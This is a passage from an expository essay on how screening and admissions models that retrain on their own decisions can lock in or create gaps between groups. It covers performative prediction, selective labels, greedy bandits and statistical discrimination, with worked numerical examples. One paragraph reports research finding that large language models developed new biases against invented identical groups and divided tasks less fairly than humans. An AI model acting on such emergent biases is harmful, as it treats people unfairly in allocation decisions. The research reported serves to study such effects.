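If the groups are identical, μ is zero and each refit multiplies any chance gap in the predictions by ε. With ε = 0.3, a gap of 20 points falls to 6 and then to 1.8. If the groups really differ by 20 points, the predicted gap settles at 28.6, permanently overstating the difference by 43%. Chance gaps disappear under this feedback, whereas they persist in the standard urn.

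A threshold can break this convergence. Suppose a school tutors every student whose predicted chance of passing is below 50%, and that students pass if tutored and fail otherwise. A model fitted to the latest year alone alternates between predicting that everyone passes and that everyone fails. This example is adapted from one by Perdomo and colleagues. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin public schools, where the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff for extra help.

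Keeping old data dampens the alternation. If the school starts by tutoring everyone and then predicts the average of all past outcomes, its predictions run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, approaching 1/2. Farina and Perdomo proved a general result of this kind for a school that picks at random among the models it has used so far. For a broad class of training methods, once the process has run long enough, no single model would have a noticeably lower average loss than this mixture on the data the mixture produces.

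Interventions meant to prevent the predicted outcome create a different problem. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give the example of a score for the risk of emergency hospital admission. If the score shows that a drug is dangerous, doctors take patients off it. These patients then do better, and a new model fitted to their old prescriptions and later outcomes underestimates the drug's danger.

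Suppose a patient's risk is 40% without help, and each point of predicted risk leads to help that lowers the true risk by half a point. Successive models predict 40%, 20%, 30% and 25%, and settle near 27%. If each predicted point instead lowers the risk by a full point, the predictions alternate between 40% and 0 forever. Liley and colleagues prove that repeated updating can either settle or alternate like this when each model uses only the latest data. The settled prediction understates the patient's risk without help, and so does every other prediction when they alternate. With two groups, this feedback counteracts a gap between them, because the group with the higher predicted risk gets more help and appears safer at the next refit.

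### Outcomes only for the people admitted

The convergence result of Perdomo and colleagues assumes that the college sees outcomes for every applicant, admitted or not. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining can fail badly without this assumption, even when the model has no effect on the population.

In their counterexample, every applicant would succeed. For 10% of applicants a feature *x* equals +1, and for the other 90% it equals −1. The model has one parameter θ, between 0 and some maximum *B*, and predicts a success probability of

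1/(1 + *e*<sup>−θ*x*</sup>).

The model accepts everyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%. With outcomes for all applicants, the best available value is θ = 0, which gives everyone a prediction of 50%, so the model accepts everyone. A higher θ would improve the predictions for the 10% but worsen them for the 90%.

Now suppose the college starts with θ slightly above zero. It accepts only the applicants with *x* = +1, all of whom succeed. On these data alone, a higher θ always gives a smaller loss, so the refit moves θ to its maximum. With *B* = 5, the predictions change as follows:

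| Applicants | Would succeed | Predicted at θ = 0.01 | Predicted after one refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = +1 (10%) | 100% | 50.2% | 99.3% |
| *x* = −1 (90%) | 100% | 49.8% | 0.7% |

The model is now as far from the right value as the allowed range permits, and refitting again leaves it there. Everyone the college accepts succeeds, so its records contain no sign of an error.

The size of the failure depends on the model's unusual form. Because the model has only one parameter, raising the prediction for one kind of applicant lowers it for the other. If each kind had its own parameter, the accepted cases would carry no information about applicants with *x* = −1, and their score would depend on the starting value or default settings. These applicants could still remain excluded, but successes among other applicants would not lower their score.

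Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a lender with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of retraining. Training only on accepted borrowers left the model further from the stable solution than their proposed method did. Reusing data from earlier models made almost no difference. Adding older data therefore doesn't necessarily help if every earlier model rejected the same people.

Selective labels can also distort a model in favour of the group that the college treated worse. Suppose half of each group's applicants are strong, with a 90% chance of graduating, and half are weak, with a 50% chance. Staff admit everyone from group A but only the strong applicants from group B. Admitted students graduate at rates of 70% in A and 90% in B, so a model whose only input is an applicant's group will favour B. Rambachan and Roth describe this reversal.

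A college that checks its admissions for fairness can miss such problems. Equality of opportunity requires that people who would succeed have the same chance of admission in both groups. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the measured gap in this chance is always zero if the college computes it only among the people it admitted. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants who would graduate, and the college admits 500 of them from A and 100 from B. The true gap is 40 percentage points. But the college only knows about the graduates it admitted, so it calculates an admission rate of 100% for both groups.

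Their lending simulations show that an algorithm meant to close a gap can miss it when it has only accepted borrowers' outcomes. Four algorithms without rejected applicants' outcomes ended with true gaps of 30 to 41 points, though three of them were designed to satisfy a fairness or other constraint. One of those three ended with a gap of 37 points when it measured fairness among accepted borrowers, and 5 points when it had everyone's outcomes.

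### How sampling noise depends on the amount of data

If a fraction *p* of admitted students graduate, an estimate of that rate from *n* students has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 80%, this is 40/√*n* percentage points, so halving the noise requires four times as many students. The table compares two groups with the same true rate of 80% and equal numbers of admitted students. The last column uses the normal approximation.

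| Students per group | Standard error of each rate | Standard error of the gap | Chance that the rates appear over 5 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 points | 11.3 points | 66% |
| 100 | 4 points | 5.7 points | 38% |
| 400 | 2 points | 2.8 points | 8% |
| 2,500 | 0.8 points | 1.1 points | 0.001% |

Most of this noise comes from the smaller group. With 900 students from A and 100 from B, the gap has a standard error of 4.2 points, barely more than the 4 points for B alone, so admitting more students from A would hardly improve the comparison.

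With outcome labels, the noise keeps falling as long as the college admits people from both groups and keeps their records. If it admits 100 people from each group every year, the standard error of each rate falls from 4 points after one year to 1 point after 16. The noise in decision labels doesn't average out, because each new decision reproduces the errors of the earlier ones. In an urn that starts with 50 balls of each colour, the final share has a standard deviation of 5 points even after millions of draws.

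Feedback from predictions to outcomes can make the noise more costly. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) derives an upper limit on the average error of a retraining method. Apart from slowly growing factors, it is proportional to

1/((1 − ρ)√*n*),

where ρ is the factor by which each refit shrinks the distance from the stable model. With ρ = 0.9, this limit is ten times as high as with no feedback, and the college would need a hundred times as much data to bring it back down.

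### The urn and the screening model compared

The table lists how features of a real screening system change the zero drift and the shrinking random changes of the standard urn.

| Feature | Effect on drift | Effect of chance |
|---|---|---|
| Large batches between refits | none | damped |
| Threshold instead of random selection | adds drift away from equality with decision labels and coarse features | no luck in the draw, but small estimation errors can decide many places |
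| Fixed number of places | removes drift in the overall acceptance rate; scarcity enlarges the ratio between groups | one group's luck becomes the other's loss |
| Short training window | none by itself; speeds up existing drift | larger, and doesn't die out |
| Parameters shared between groups | removes drift caused by one group's own record; can add a lasting error if the groups differ | damped |
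| Human overrides | adds drift toward the reviewers' own judgment | damped if that judgment is independent of past admissions |
| Labels from elsewhere | adds drift toward the level in those labels | damped |

**Batch size.** *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes repeated training on a model's own output as a random walk whose spread depends mainly on how much data each round uses. Suppose a college admits applicants at random according to their predicted probabilities, starts with a 50% admission rate, and retrains its model each round on only the latest 400 decisions. The rate typically moves by 2.5 points in one round and by about 10 points over 16 rounds. With 40,000 decisions per round, the typical change over 16 rounds is about 1 point. If the batch instead starts at 400 and doubles every round, the typical total change never exceeds about 3.5 points.

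With a fixed threshold, the overall acceptance rate can change. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, model a college that retrains partly on its own labels while applicants improve their files to pass last year's model. They prove that the acceptance rate rises every year, because each new batch contains more positive labels than the existing data. If human labels are scarce enough, the college eventually accepts everyone. In experiments with one human label for every 20 from the model, the rate tended toward 100%. If the college had a fixed number of places, it would have to raise the cutoff instead.

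Pokharel and colleagues conclude that ranking applicants for scarce places magnifies small leads. It also magnifies small estimation errors. Suppose the true scores of two groups, A and B, follow the same bell curve, but the model underestimates B's scores by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the college admits half of all applicants, A's selection rate is 8% higher than B's in relative terms. If it admits 5%, A's rate is about 23% higher. With decision labels, the next model learns from this larger ratio.

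**Shared or separate parameters.** In the urn, each colour has its own count. A screening model may use the same parameters for both groups, so a good year for students from A also raises the scores of similar applicants from B. If both groups have a success rate of 80%, pooling 900 students from A with 100 from B reduces the standard error of B's estimated rate from 4 points to 1.3. But if B's true rate is 85% and A's is 80%, the pooled estimate is 4.5 points too low for B, and more data in the same proportions won't correct the error.

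Sharing can also fill gaps in the records. In the example with strong and weak applicants, the college admits no weak applicants from B, but it could estimate their success rate from similar applicants in A. This works only if the model can distinguish strong applicants from weak ones and strength predicts success equally well in both groups.

**Human overrides.** *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses "stable signal" to mean the part of a label that doesn't depend on the current model. Suppose a committee's rating of each applicant is 10% its own assessment and 90% the model's score, and the college trains the next model on these ratings. In Hardt's equations, each refit removes a tenth of the distance between the model and the committee's own assessment. If a 20-point gap between groups arose by chance and is absent from the committee's own assessment, it halves in about 7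 refits and falls to 2 points in 22.

So human judgment can prevail even if staff mostly follow the model, but that judgment includes the committee's prejudices as well as its knowledge. The result also assumes that every kind of applicant keeps appearing in the training data. A committee can meet this condition by rating everyone, but a college can't if it trains only on the outcomes of people above a cutoff.

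Human judgment is an unstable signal if it depends on who was admitted earlier. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) models hiring committees that judge candidates differently depending on whom the organisation has hired so far. When such a committee overrides a screening model, it can reinforce a chance lead instead of correcting it.

**Training window.** *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) distinguishes "accumulate", which keeps all data from earlier rounds, from "replace", which keeps only the newest. For linear regression on a model's own output, *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that the estimated coefficients under accumulate are a martingale, so their expected value stays constant, as a group's expected share does in an urn. Under replace, the process collapses with probability one, which parallels how an urn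 with a short memory loses a group.

A college might get labels from outside its own admissions by buying graduation data from other institutions or having independent experts label a random sample of applicants. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves that the long-run behaviour of repeated training is qualitatively different when an outside source contributes even a little data.

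The training window determines how fast the outside labels shrink the gap between the groups. Suppose these labels make up a tenth of each year's new data and show no gap, while the model supplies the rest by sampling. By Hardt's formulas, the gap halves in about 7 refits if the college keeps only the latest year's data. If it keeps everything, the number of years must grow roughly a thousandfold for the gap to halve, as in the urn that fills a tenth of its places from outside.

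## Why an underestimated group may never be reassessed

A college that sees outcomes only for the people it admits can correct an overestimate of a group but not an underestimate. If the model overestimates a group, the college admits some applicants who do worse than predicted, and the next refit lowers the estimate. But if the model underestimates a group, the college rejects applicants from that group and gets no new outcomes that could raise the estimate.

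### A worked example of one-sided learning

Suppose students from groups A and B both succeed 60% of the time, but the college doesn't know this. It admits ten students from each group as a trial. After that, it admits a group only if at least 50% of its trial students succeeded. A group fails this test if four or fewer of its ten students succeed, which happens about 17% of the time. The chance that the college shuts out exactly one of the two identical groups is therefore about 28%. With 100 trial students from each group, the chance of shutting out a given group falls to about 2%.

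These figures assume that the college tests each group only once. If it recalculates the success rate after every later admission, an unlucky run at any time can end the group's admissions. Let the group's lead be its number of successes minus its number of failures. The college stops admitting the group when the lead reaches −1. Each admission raises the lead by one with probability 0.6 and lowers it by one with probability 0.4, so a lead of *w* eventually falls to −1 with probability

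(0.4/0.6)<sup>*w*+1</sup>.

For example, a group with six successes in ten has a lead of 2 and a 30% chance of being excluded later. Averaged over all possible trial results, rechecking raises the risk of exclusion from 17% to 41% after a trial of ten, and from 2% to 3.5% after a trial of 100. With no trial, the risk is 67%.

The risk also depends on how far the true success rate is above the cutoff:

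| Trial students | True rate 60%, tested once | True rate 60%, rechecked | True rate 52%, tested once | True rate 52%, rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 41% | 33% | 86% |
| 100 | 2% | 3.5% | 31% | 66% |
| 1,000 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 10% | 20% |

A trial of 100 students is therefore enough to protect a group that clears the cutoff easily, but a group that barely clears it may need a trial of thousands.

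Rechecking does correct overestimates of a group. A group with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of passing a trial of ten students, but its lead of successes over failures then shrinks by an average of 0.2 per admission, and the college will eventually stop admitting the group. If seven of the ten trial students succeeded, the college stops after an average of 25 more admissions.

### Choosing between groups

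When places are limited, a group needs a better record than its rivals. Choosing between groups is then a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option they chose. A greedy chooser always picks the option with the best record. A chooser can instead explore, sometimes picking an option to learn about it.

*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, by Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), includes a standard example of how a greedy chooser, which always picks the option with the best average so far, can fail. Each of two options has been tried once, and the better option happened to fail while the other succeeded. The better option's average is zero, and the other's will always be above zero, so the chooser never tries the better option again. If two groups both succeed 60% of the time and the college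 has one past student from each, there is a 48% chance that one succeeded and the other failed. A greedy college would then give every later place to the group whose student succeeded.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) proves that a greedy chooser with two options of different quality eventually settles on one for good. If it kept switching, it would learn the true average of both and stop choosing the worse one. But it may settle on the worse one before it has learned the better one's true average. Only the option with the higher observed average gets new results, so the lower of the two observed averages can never rise.

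Banihashem and colleagues prove that a series of decision-makers can collectively explore too little even when each makes a few choices in a row and can learn from their own early ones. An admissions director with a five-year term, for example, could gain from trying an unfamiliar group in the first year. In the model, there is still a positive probability that the decision-makers give up on the better option after a limited number of tries, and the expected total loss grows in proportion to time.

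Even a chooser who explores can end up with false beliefs about the groups it chose less often. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, simulated players who chose 40 times among four groups, each of which helped them 90% of the time. The players began by expecting 50% from every group, and their chance of picking a group equaled the probability that it was the best, given their experience so far. They tended to settle on one group and underestimate the others, because they had too little experience with those to move far from the initial 50%. Two online experiments with 2,404 people produced the same pattern.

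Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted this kind of experiment for language models in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. The models also developed new biases about invented groups that did not differ, and they divided tasks among the groups less fairly than human participants did. The effect was stronger in newer and larger models.

### Hiring without prejudice

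A real screening model scores individuals, which makes exclusion less automatic than in these examples. Komiyama and Noda (2024) studied this case in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*. In each round of their model, a firm hires one worker from a set of candidates that includes *K*<sub>1</sub> people from a majority group and *K*<sub>2</sub> from a minority. Each candidate has observable characteristics *x*, such as grades, and a skill *y* that firms see only after hiring:

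*y* = *x* · θ + ε,

where θ is a set of weights and ε is unpredictable. The true weights are the same for both groups. The firms don't know that, and estimate them separately for each group because a grade or reference letter could mean different things in different groups.

They use ridge regression, a version of linear regression that penalises large weights. With a single characteristic, the estimate for a group is

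θ̂ = Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + λ),

where the sums cover all past hires from that group and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When there are few past hires, the penalty pulls the estimate strongly toward zero. After an initial phase with a fixed number of hires from each group, every firm picks the candidate with the highest predicted skill. No firm is prejudiced, and all of them share their data.

Komiyama and Noda define perpetual underestimation as the case in which firms hire nobody from a group after the initial phase. They measure the cost by adding up, over *N* rounds, how much better the best available candidate was than the person hired, judged by the true weights. This total is the loss, or regret. A 2021 working-paper version gives two main theorems about it, both for characteristics that follow a bell curve:

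- **Equal groups.** If each round has one candidate from each group, the expected loss is at most *C*√*N*.
- **Unequal groups.** If each round has one minority candidate and more than log<sub>2</sub> *N* majority candidates, with a single characteristic, firms perpetually underestimate the minority with probability at least *c*. The expected loss is then at least *c*(*N* − *N*<sub>0</sub>)/*K*, where *N*<sub>0</sub> is the length of the initial phase and *K* is the number of candidates per round.

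*C* and *c* can change with *N*, but no faster than a power of log *N*. Ignoring those changes, a hundred times as many hires raises the total loss at most tenfold in the equal case, so the average loss per hire falls to a tenth or less, whereas in the unequal case the average doesn't fall.

In the published abstract, Komiyama and Noda write that even a marginal imbalance between the groups frequently leads to perpetual underestimation. The working paper's theorem requires a larger imbalance of at least log<sub>2</sub> *N* majority candidates for every minority candidate, where *N* is the number of hires. That means at least ten for 1,000 hires and 20 for a million. Their simulations had two minority candidates per round and 2, 10, 30 or 100 majority candidates. Perpetual underestimation was rare with equal numbers and became more frequent as the majority grew. The simulations didn't cover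 ratios between one to one and five to one.

### How varied applicants can rescue a group

When the groups are equal in size, an underestimated minority recovers because the majority candidate is sometimes weak. The minority candidate can then get the job despite the low estimate, and the firm learns something about the minority. When there are many majority candidates, at least one of them is almost always good. The chance that all *K*<sub>1</sub> of them have below-average characteristics is (1/2)<sup>*K*<sub>1</sub></sup>. If *K*<sub>1</sub> is more than log<sub>2</sub> *N*, this chance is less than 1/*N*, so one would expect fewer than one such round in all *N* rounds.

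The table gives the chance that a single minority candidate gets the job. It uses one characteristic with the mean (3) and standard deviation (2) from Komiyama and Noda's simulations, and assumes that firms know the majority's weight exactly.

| Majority candidates | Minority's weight correct | Minority's weight half the true value | Minority's weight close to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 7% |
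| 2 | 33% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.07% | about 2 in a trillion |

When there is one majority candidate, a firm that severely underestimates the minority still hires from it about once every 15 rounds, so the error soon shrinks. When there are ten majority candidates, a firm that sets the minority's weight at half its true value has about a 50% chance of hiring nobody from the minority in 1,000 rounds.

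Recovery also depends on how much applicants' observed characteristics vary. If the standard deviation is 1 instead of 2, a lone minority candidate whose predicted skill is close to zero gets the job in about one round in 740 instead of one in 15. If all applicants had the same observed characteristics, that candidate would never get the job.

When group sizes stay fixed, the exclusion in this model isn't strictly permanent. A bell curve has no lower limit, so a round in which all the majority candidates are weak will eventually occur. But the chance of this in any given round is two in a trillion, so no firm would last long enough for it to happen.

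More initial data make exclusion less likely. Komiyama and Noda found that, with ten majority and two minority candidates per round, it took at least 50 initial hires to mitigate the problem. Only about eight of those hires would come from the minority.

### When accuracy depends on recent hires

The firms in Komiyama and Noda's model keep their data forever. In *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, Baek and Makhdoumi instead model a firm whose ability to judge a group depends on how many members of that group it hired recently, because old data go out of date and employees who understand applicants from a background similar to their own eventually leave.

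Skill in each group follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The firm sees each applicant's skill plus random noise with variance σ². Because it knows how noisy its signal is, it discounts the signal *O* and estimates the applicant's skill as

*O*/(1 + σ²).

The firm hires everyone whose estimated skill is above a threshold τ. Suppose τ = 1 and an applicant's signal is 3. If σ² is 1.24, the estimate is 1.34 and the firm hires the applicant. If σ² is 2.1, the estimate is 0.97 and the firm doesn't.

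The firm therefore hires a fraction

*q* = 1 − Φ(τ√(1 + σ²))

of the group, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below *z*. More noise means fewer hires. The noise in the next round depends on the number of hires in this one:

σ²(*t*+1) = 1/(*P* · *q*(*t*))<sup>*b*</sup>,

where *P* is the size of the group and *b* determines how strongly hiring reduces noise. With *b* = 1, doubling the number of hires halves the noise variance, as it does for a sample average.

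For τ = 1 and *b* = 1, a fixed point of the noise variance requires

σ² · [1 − Φ(√(1 + σ²))] = 1/*P*.

The left side is zero when there is no noise, rises to a maximum of 0.0855 at a noise variance of about 1.6, and then falls back toward zero. If 1/*P* is below that maximum, there are two fixed points. For a group of size 12, 1/*P* is 0.0833, and the fixed points are at about 1.24 and 2.0. The lower one is stable, and at that point the firm hires 6.7% of the group. The upper one is a tipping point. If the noise variance starts below it, the variance moves toward 1.24. If it starts above, the variance grows without limit and hiring falls to zero. For a group of size 10, 1/*P* is 0.1 and there is no fixed point, so hiring always ends.

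Two groups of size 12 that start on either side of the tipping point separate slowly at first:

| Round | Hiring rate, starting at σ² = 1.9 | Hiring rate, starting at σ² = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 12 | 5.5% | practically 0 |
| Long run | 6.7% | 0 |

Baek and Makhdoumi prove the general result. For a given group size, zero hiring is the only stable outcome if the threshold τ is high enough. If τ is lower, there are exactly two stable outcomes, zero hiring and a positive hiring rate, with a tipping point between them. Letting the noise depend on several past rounds doesn't change the stable outcomes or the tipping point.

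The result depends on Baek and Makhdoumi's assumption that τ is above the group's average skill, which means the firm hires an applicant only if it has convincing evidence of their skill. If τ were below the average, more noise would, by the same formula, raise the hiring rate, because the firm would hire applicants unless it had convincing evidence against them.

### Small groups and scarce places

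The same equation gives the outcomes for other group sizes. A firm that could observe skill perfectly would hire 15.9% of any group.

| Group size *P* | Stable positive hiring rate | Noise variance at the tipping point | Hiring rate at the tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | none | none |
| 12 | 6.7% | 2.0 | 4.2% |
| 24 | 12.4% | 4.6 | 0.9% |
| 120 | 15.2% | 8.6 | 0.1% |

Baek and Makhdoumi prove in general that a smaller group needs a more accurate initial assessment to avoid exclusion, and that its hiring rate is lower even if it avoids exclusion. A gap in selection rates between a small and a large group can therefore be stable even when both have the same skills and neither had bad luck.

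*P* measures a group's number of applicants in units of hires. With *b* = 1, one unit is the number of hires that brings the noise variance down to 1, the same as the variance in skill. If that takes 50 hires, a group with *P* = 12 has 600 applicants and one with *P* = 120 has 6,000. A group therefore needs fewer applicants to be safe if the model can learn to judge it from fewer hires.

The model treats each group as a continuous mass, so its only randomness is the starting noise. In a real group of 600, the number of hires would vary from year to year. At the stable rate, the firm would hire about 40 people a year from the group, which would cross the tipping point if the firm hired 25 or fewer. If hires were independent, the probability of this would be about 0.5% each year. With ten times as many applicants, it would practically never happen. Even after a bad year, a lucky one might bring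 the group back.

Competition for a fixed number of places makes exclusion more likely. Baek and Makhdoumi also analyse a firm that fills its places with the applicants from two groups who have the highest estimated skills. If places are scarce enough, a group with a lower initial hiring rate eventually gets none, unless it is the larger group. If both groups start with the same hiring rate, the smaller one gets none. Both groups can keep a positive rate if there are places for nearly half of all applicants and the groups start with similar rates. The rates then become equal if the groups are the same size, but the smaller group's rate stays lower if their sizes differ slightly.

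Having more applicants for the same number of places also favors the group that the firm judges more accurately. Suppose two groups of equal size have noise variances of 0.5 and 1. If there are places for 10% of applicants, the first group gets 58% of the places. Its share rises to 62% if the number of applicants doubles, and to 71% if there are ten times as many. These figures are for a single round, before any feedback from the new hires.

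### A simulated hiring system

Baek and Makhdoumi also tested whether these outcomes appear when a firm uses ordinary machine learning instead of their noise formula. Each round of their simulation had 5,000 applicants from one group, with ten features each. An applicant's skill was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The firm estimated the weights by regularised linear regression, which shrinks estimates toward zero. It trained its first model on between 50 and 2,000 randomly chosen applicants whose skill was known. In each round, it hired everyone with a predicted skill above a threshold and then refitted the weights using only that round's hires. Baek and Makhdoumi ran each setting 300 times for 100 rounds.

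The threshold was set so that a firm that knew the true weights would hire a target share of applicants. With a target of 30%, every run ended either with no hiring or with a hiring rate between 20% and 25%, and the positive rates averaged 22.4%. Runs with small initial datasets ended with no hiring, while those with large ones ended at the positive rate. When the initial dataset was large but each round had fewer applicants, the final rate was lower, and the smallest groups ended at zero.

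Baek and Makhdoumi caution that regularisation is a main cause of these results. When the firm has little data, shrinkage pulls the weights toward zero, so the predicted skills are all close to zero and few applicants reach the threshold. The firm then has even less data for the next refit, which increases the shrinkage. Shrinkage also explains most of the difference between the 22.4% hiring rate and the 30% target. The firm would hire 22.4% if the spread of its predicted skills were about 69% of what it should be.

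### Models without shrinkage or with shared data

Without regularisation, the collapse in this simulation would probably disappear. When data are scarce, ordinary least squares makes the weights noisier rather than shrinking them, which spreads the predicted skills out further. With only 20 randomly chosen hires, predicted skills would typically be about 5% too spread out, and the firm would hire about 31% of applicants instead of 30%. So a group with little data would get slightly too many places and would keep supplying new data.

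But removing regularisation doesn't always remove the risk of exclusion. In the example with ten trial students, the college used plain success rates with no shrinkage and still excluded groups by chance. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, analyse when this can happen to a greedy chooser that uses ordinary least squares. They assume that the chooser considers a finite set of possible payoffs that includes the true ones, and prove that it can get stuck for good exactly when this set contains a "decoy". A decoy is a false description of the options that leads to a worse choice but correctly predicts the result of that choice.

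Suppose students from group A succeed 60% of the time and students from group B 70%. A model that puts A at 60% and B at 50% is a decoy because it leads the college to admit only from A, whose students then succeed at the predicted rate. If the college knew that B's rate was ten points higher than A's, the data from A would rule the decoy out. Slivkins and colleagues find that decoys exist in most of the common bandit problems they examine. Linear models that use individual characteristics are an exception if applicants are varied enough, which is consistent with Komiyama and Noda's result for equal groups. Even where decoys exist, the probability of getting stuck on one can be very small.

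Baek and Makhdoumi represent pooling across groups by capping the noise variance, because data from other groups would still be informative after the firm stopped hiring from the group in question. Stronger pooling means a lower cap. For a group of size 12, any cap below the tipping point of 2.0 brings the hiring rate to 6.7% regardless of where it starts. Under weaker pooling, with a cap of 2.5, there are still two stable outcomes, but the worse one is a hiring rate of 3.1% instead of zero.

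Sharing weights across groups assumes that the other groups' data are accurate for group B. If the shared weights are too low for B, the college may reject B's applicants and never see the outcomes that would reveal the mistake.

### Exclusion instead of a random share

In a Pólya urn, each early draw shifts the final share, which can end up anywhere between 0 and 100%. In Baek and Makhdoumi's model, early luck affects a group's final hiring rate only if it takes the group across the tipping point. Groups of size 12 that start with noise variances of 1.3 and 1.9 both end with a hiring rate of 6.7%, while one that starts at 2.1 ends with a rate of zero.

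The amount of data therefore affects the urn and the college differently. An urn that starts with 500 balls of each colour still has a final share that varies from run to run by about 1.6 percentage points. If a college admits 1,000 students on trial from a group with a 60% success rate, the chance of wrongly excluding the group is less than one in a billion.

In an urn, the two groups' shares always add up to 100%, so one group's share can grow only if the other's shrinks. With a fixed cutoff, excluding one group doesn't have to benefit the other. After a single test of ten students from each group, the college admits both groups in about 70% of cases, only one in 28%, and neither in 3%.

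## When admission changes the applicants themselves

A college can create a lasting gap without misjudging anyone. If attending college makes people more skilled, or encourages others from their group to apply or to study, this year's admissions change the people who apply later. More accurate data wouldn't close such a gap, because by then the groups really differ.

### Identical groups and perfectly measured merit

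Pokharel and colleagues study this loop under a selection rule that is as fair as they can make it. Two groups, A and B, have *N* people each. Each person is either a high type, who is likely to succeed, or a low type, and the college can tell which. The college can admit a fraction α of the whole population, where α is less than one half.

The college admits high types first. If there are too few places for all of them, it admits the same fraction from each group. If places are left over, it admits low types at the same rate from both groups. Pokharel and colleagues prove that no other non-random rule fills every place, puts high types first and treats people of the same type equally.

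Everyone who attends college is a high type in the next generation with probability *p*. High types whom the college rejects stay high with a much smaller probability *q*, and rejected low types stay low. From any starting point, the expected share of high types tends to α*p* in both groups, even if the groups differ in size. With α = 0.3 and *p* = 0.9, this limit is 27%.

The gap closes because of the leftover places. Let *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub> be the groups' shares of high types, and let *X* be their sum. When *X* is below 2α, the college admits every high type and a fraction (2α − *X*)/(2 − *X*) of the low types. The fraction of group A that gets in is therefore

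*x*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *x*<sub>A</sub>)(2α − *X*)/(2 − *X*).

Subtracting the same expression for B leaves (*x*<sub>A</sub> − *x*<sub>B</sub>)(2 − 2α)/(2 − *X*). A fraction *p* of these students become high types, and nobody else does, so each generation multiplies the expected gap by

*p*(2 − 2α)/(2 − *X*).

This factor is always below 1. Once *X* has settled at 2α*p*, which is 0.54 here, the factor is 0.9 × 1.4/1.46, or about 0.86. A gap then halves every 4.7 generations, which is more than a century if a generation lasts 25 years.

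The trailing group has more low types, so it gets more of the leftover places. The number of these places depends on how often college fails to produce a high type. The fraction of the gap that closes each generation is (1 − *p*)/(1 − α*p*). The table uses α = 0.3.

| *p* | Places left for low types | Gap closed per generation | Generations to halve a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 30% | 38% | 1.5 |
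| 0.90 | 10% | 14% | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 1.4% | 48 |

In simulations with 2,000 people per group, raising *p* from 0.70 to 0.96 made the return to equality take almost seven times as long.

When there are more high types than places, low types get no places. Both groups' shares of high types are then multiplied by the same factor each generation, so the ratio between them stays constant on average, as it does in the neutral urn. If *q* = 0.4 and the groups start with 10% and 70% high types, two generations later they have about 7% and 48%, still a ratio of one to seven. By then there are too few high types to fill the places, and the trailing group starts to catch up.

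### Gaps that appear by chance

Luck determines which students succeed, which adds a random change to the gap in every generation. When there are enough places for all high types, this change has a variance of 2α*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. With the factor of 0.86, the gap's long-run standard deviation is about 0.46/√*N*, which is 15 percentage points with 10 people per group, 4.6 points with 100 and half a point with 10,000. On average, 27% of each group are high types.

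Pokharel and colleagues report larger numbers because they measure the biggest gap in 100 generations. They divide it by 2α, which is roughly the gap if one group had all the high types. With places for 10% of the population, this normalised gap approaches 1 when *N* is near 10 and is about 0.5 when *N* is near 100.

The figure for *N* = 10 is less striking than it seems because the college then has two places for 20 people, and the gap reaches its maximum whenever the only two high types belong to the same group. With *N* = 100, the standard deviation of the gap in any one generation is about 3 points, or 0.15 after the same normalisation.

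Pokharel and colleagues accept that university applicant pools are usually too large for chance alone to matter much. They suggest that chance matters more in promotions within a firm, small fellowships and youth sport.

### A bonus for the leading group

Their second model gives a bonus ε only to the group with more high types. If the college rejects a member of that group, that person has an extra chance ε of being a high type in the next generation, perhaps because successful acquaintances help them find good jobs.

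Any positive ε produces a lasting gap. When the groups are nearly equal, the college rejects a fraction 1 − α of the leading group, so the bonus adds about (1 − α)ε to the gap each generation. The leftover places remove a fraction (1 − *p*)/(1 − α*p*) of it. These two effects balance when the gap is about

ε(1 − α)(1 − α*p*)/(1 − *p*).

With α = 0.3 and *p* = 0.9, a small bonus therefore produces a gap about five times as large. For ε = 0.03, the full equations give 35% high types in the leading group and 20% in the other, and the leading group gets 62% of the places.

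A larger bonus excludes the trailing group altogether. Suppose A fills every place, which means that a fraction 2α of its members attend college. In the next generation, 2α*p* of A's members are high types because of college and (1 − 2α)ε because of the bonus. If these add up to at least 2α, A's high types can fill every place again, and B gets none. The condition is

ε ≥ 2α(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2α).

For α = 0.3 and *p* = 0.9, the threshold is 0.15. It rises steeply with the number of places. With places for 10% of the population, a bonus of 0.025 is enough to exclude the trailing group, while with places for 40% it takes a bonus of 0.4.

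Pokharel and colleagues also ran a simulation in which ability is a continuous score. Each group had 500 people whose starting abilities had a standard deviation of 1. The college admitted the highest scorers, whose ability then rose by an average of 1. Children inherited their parents' ability with some random variation. If one group had more students admitted, its rejected members got a bonus in the next generation.

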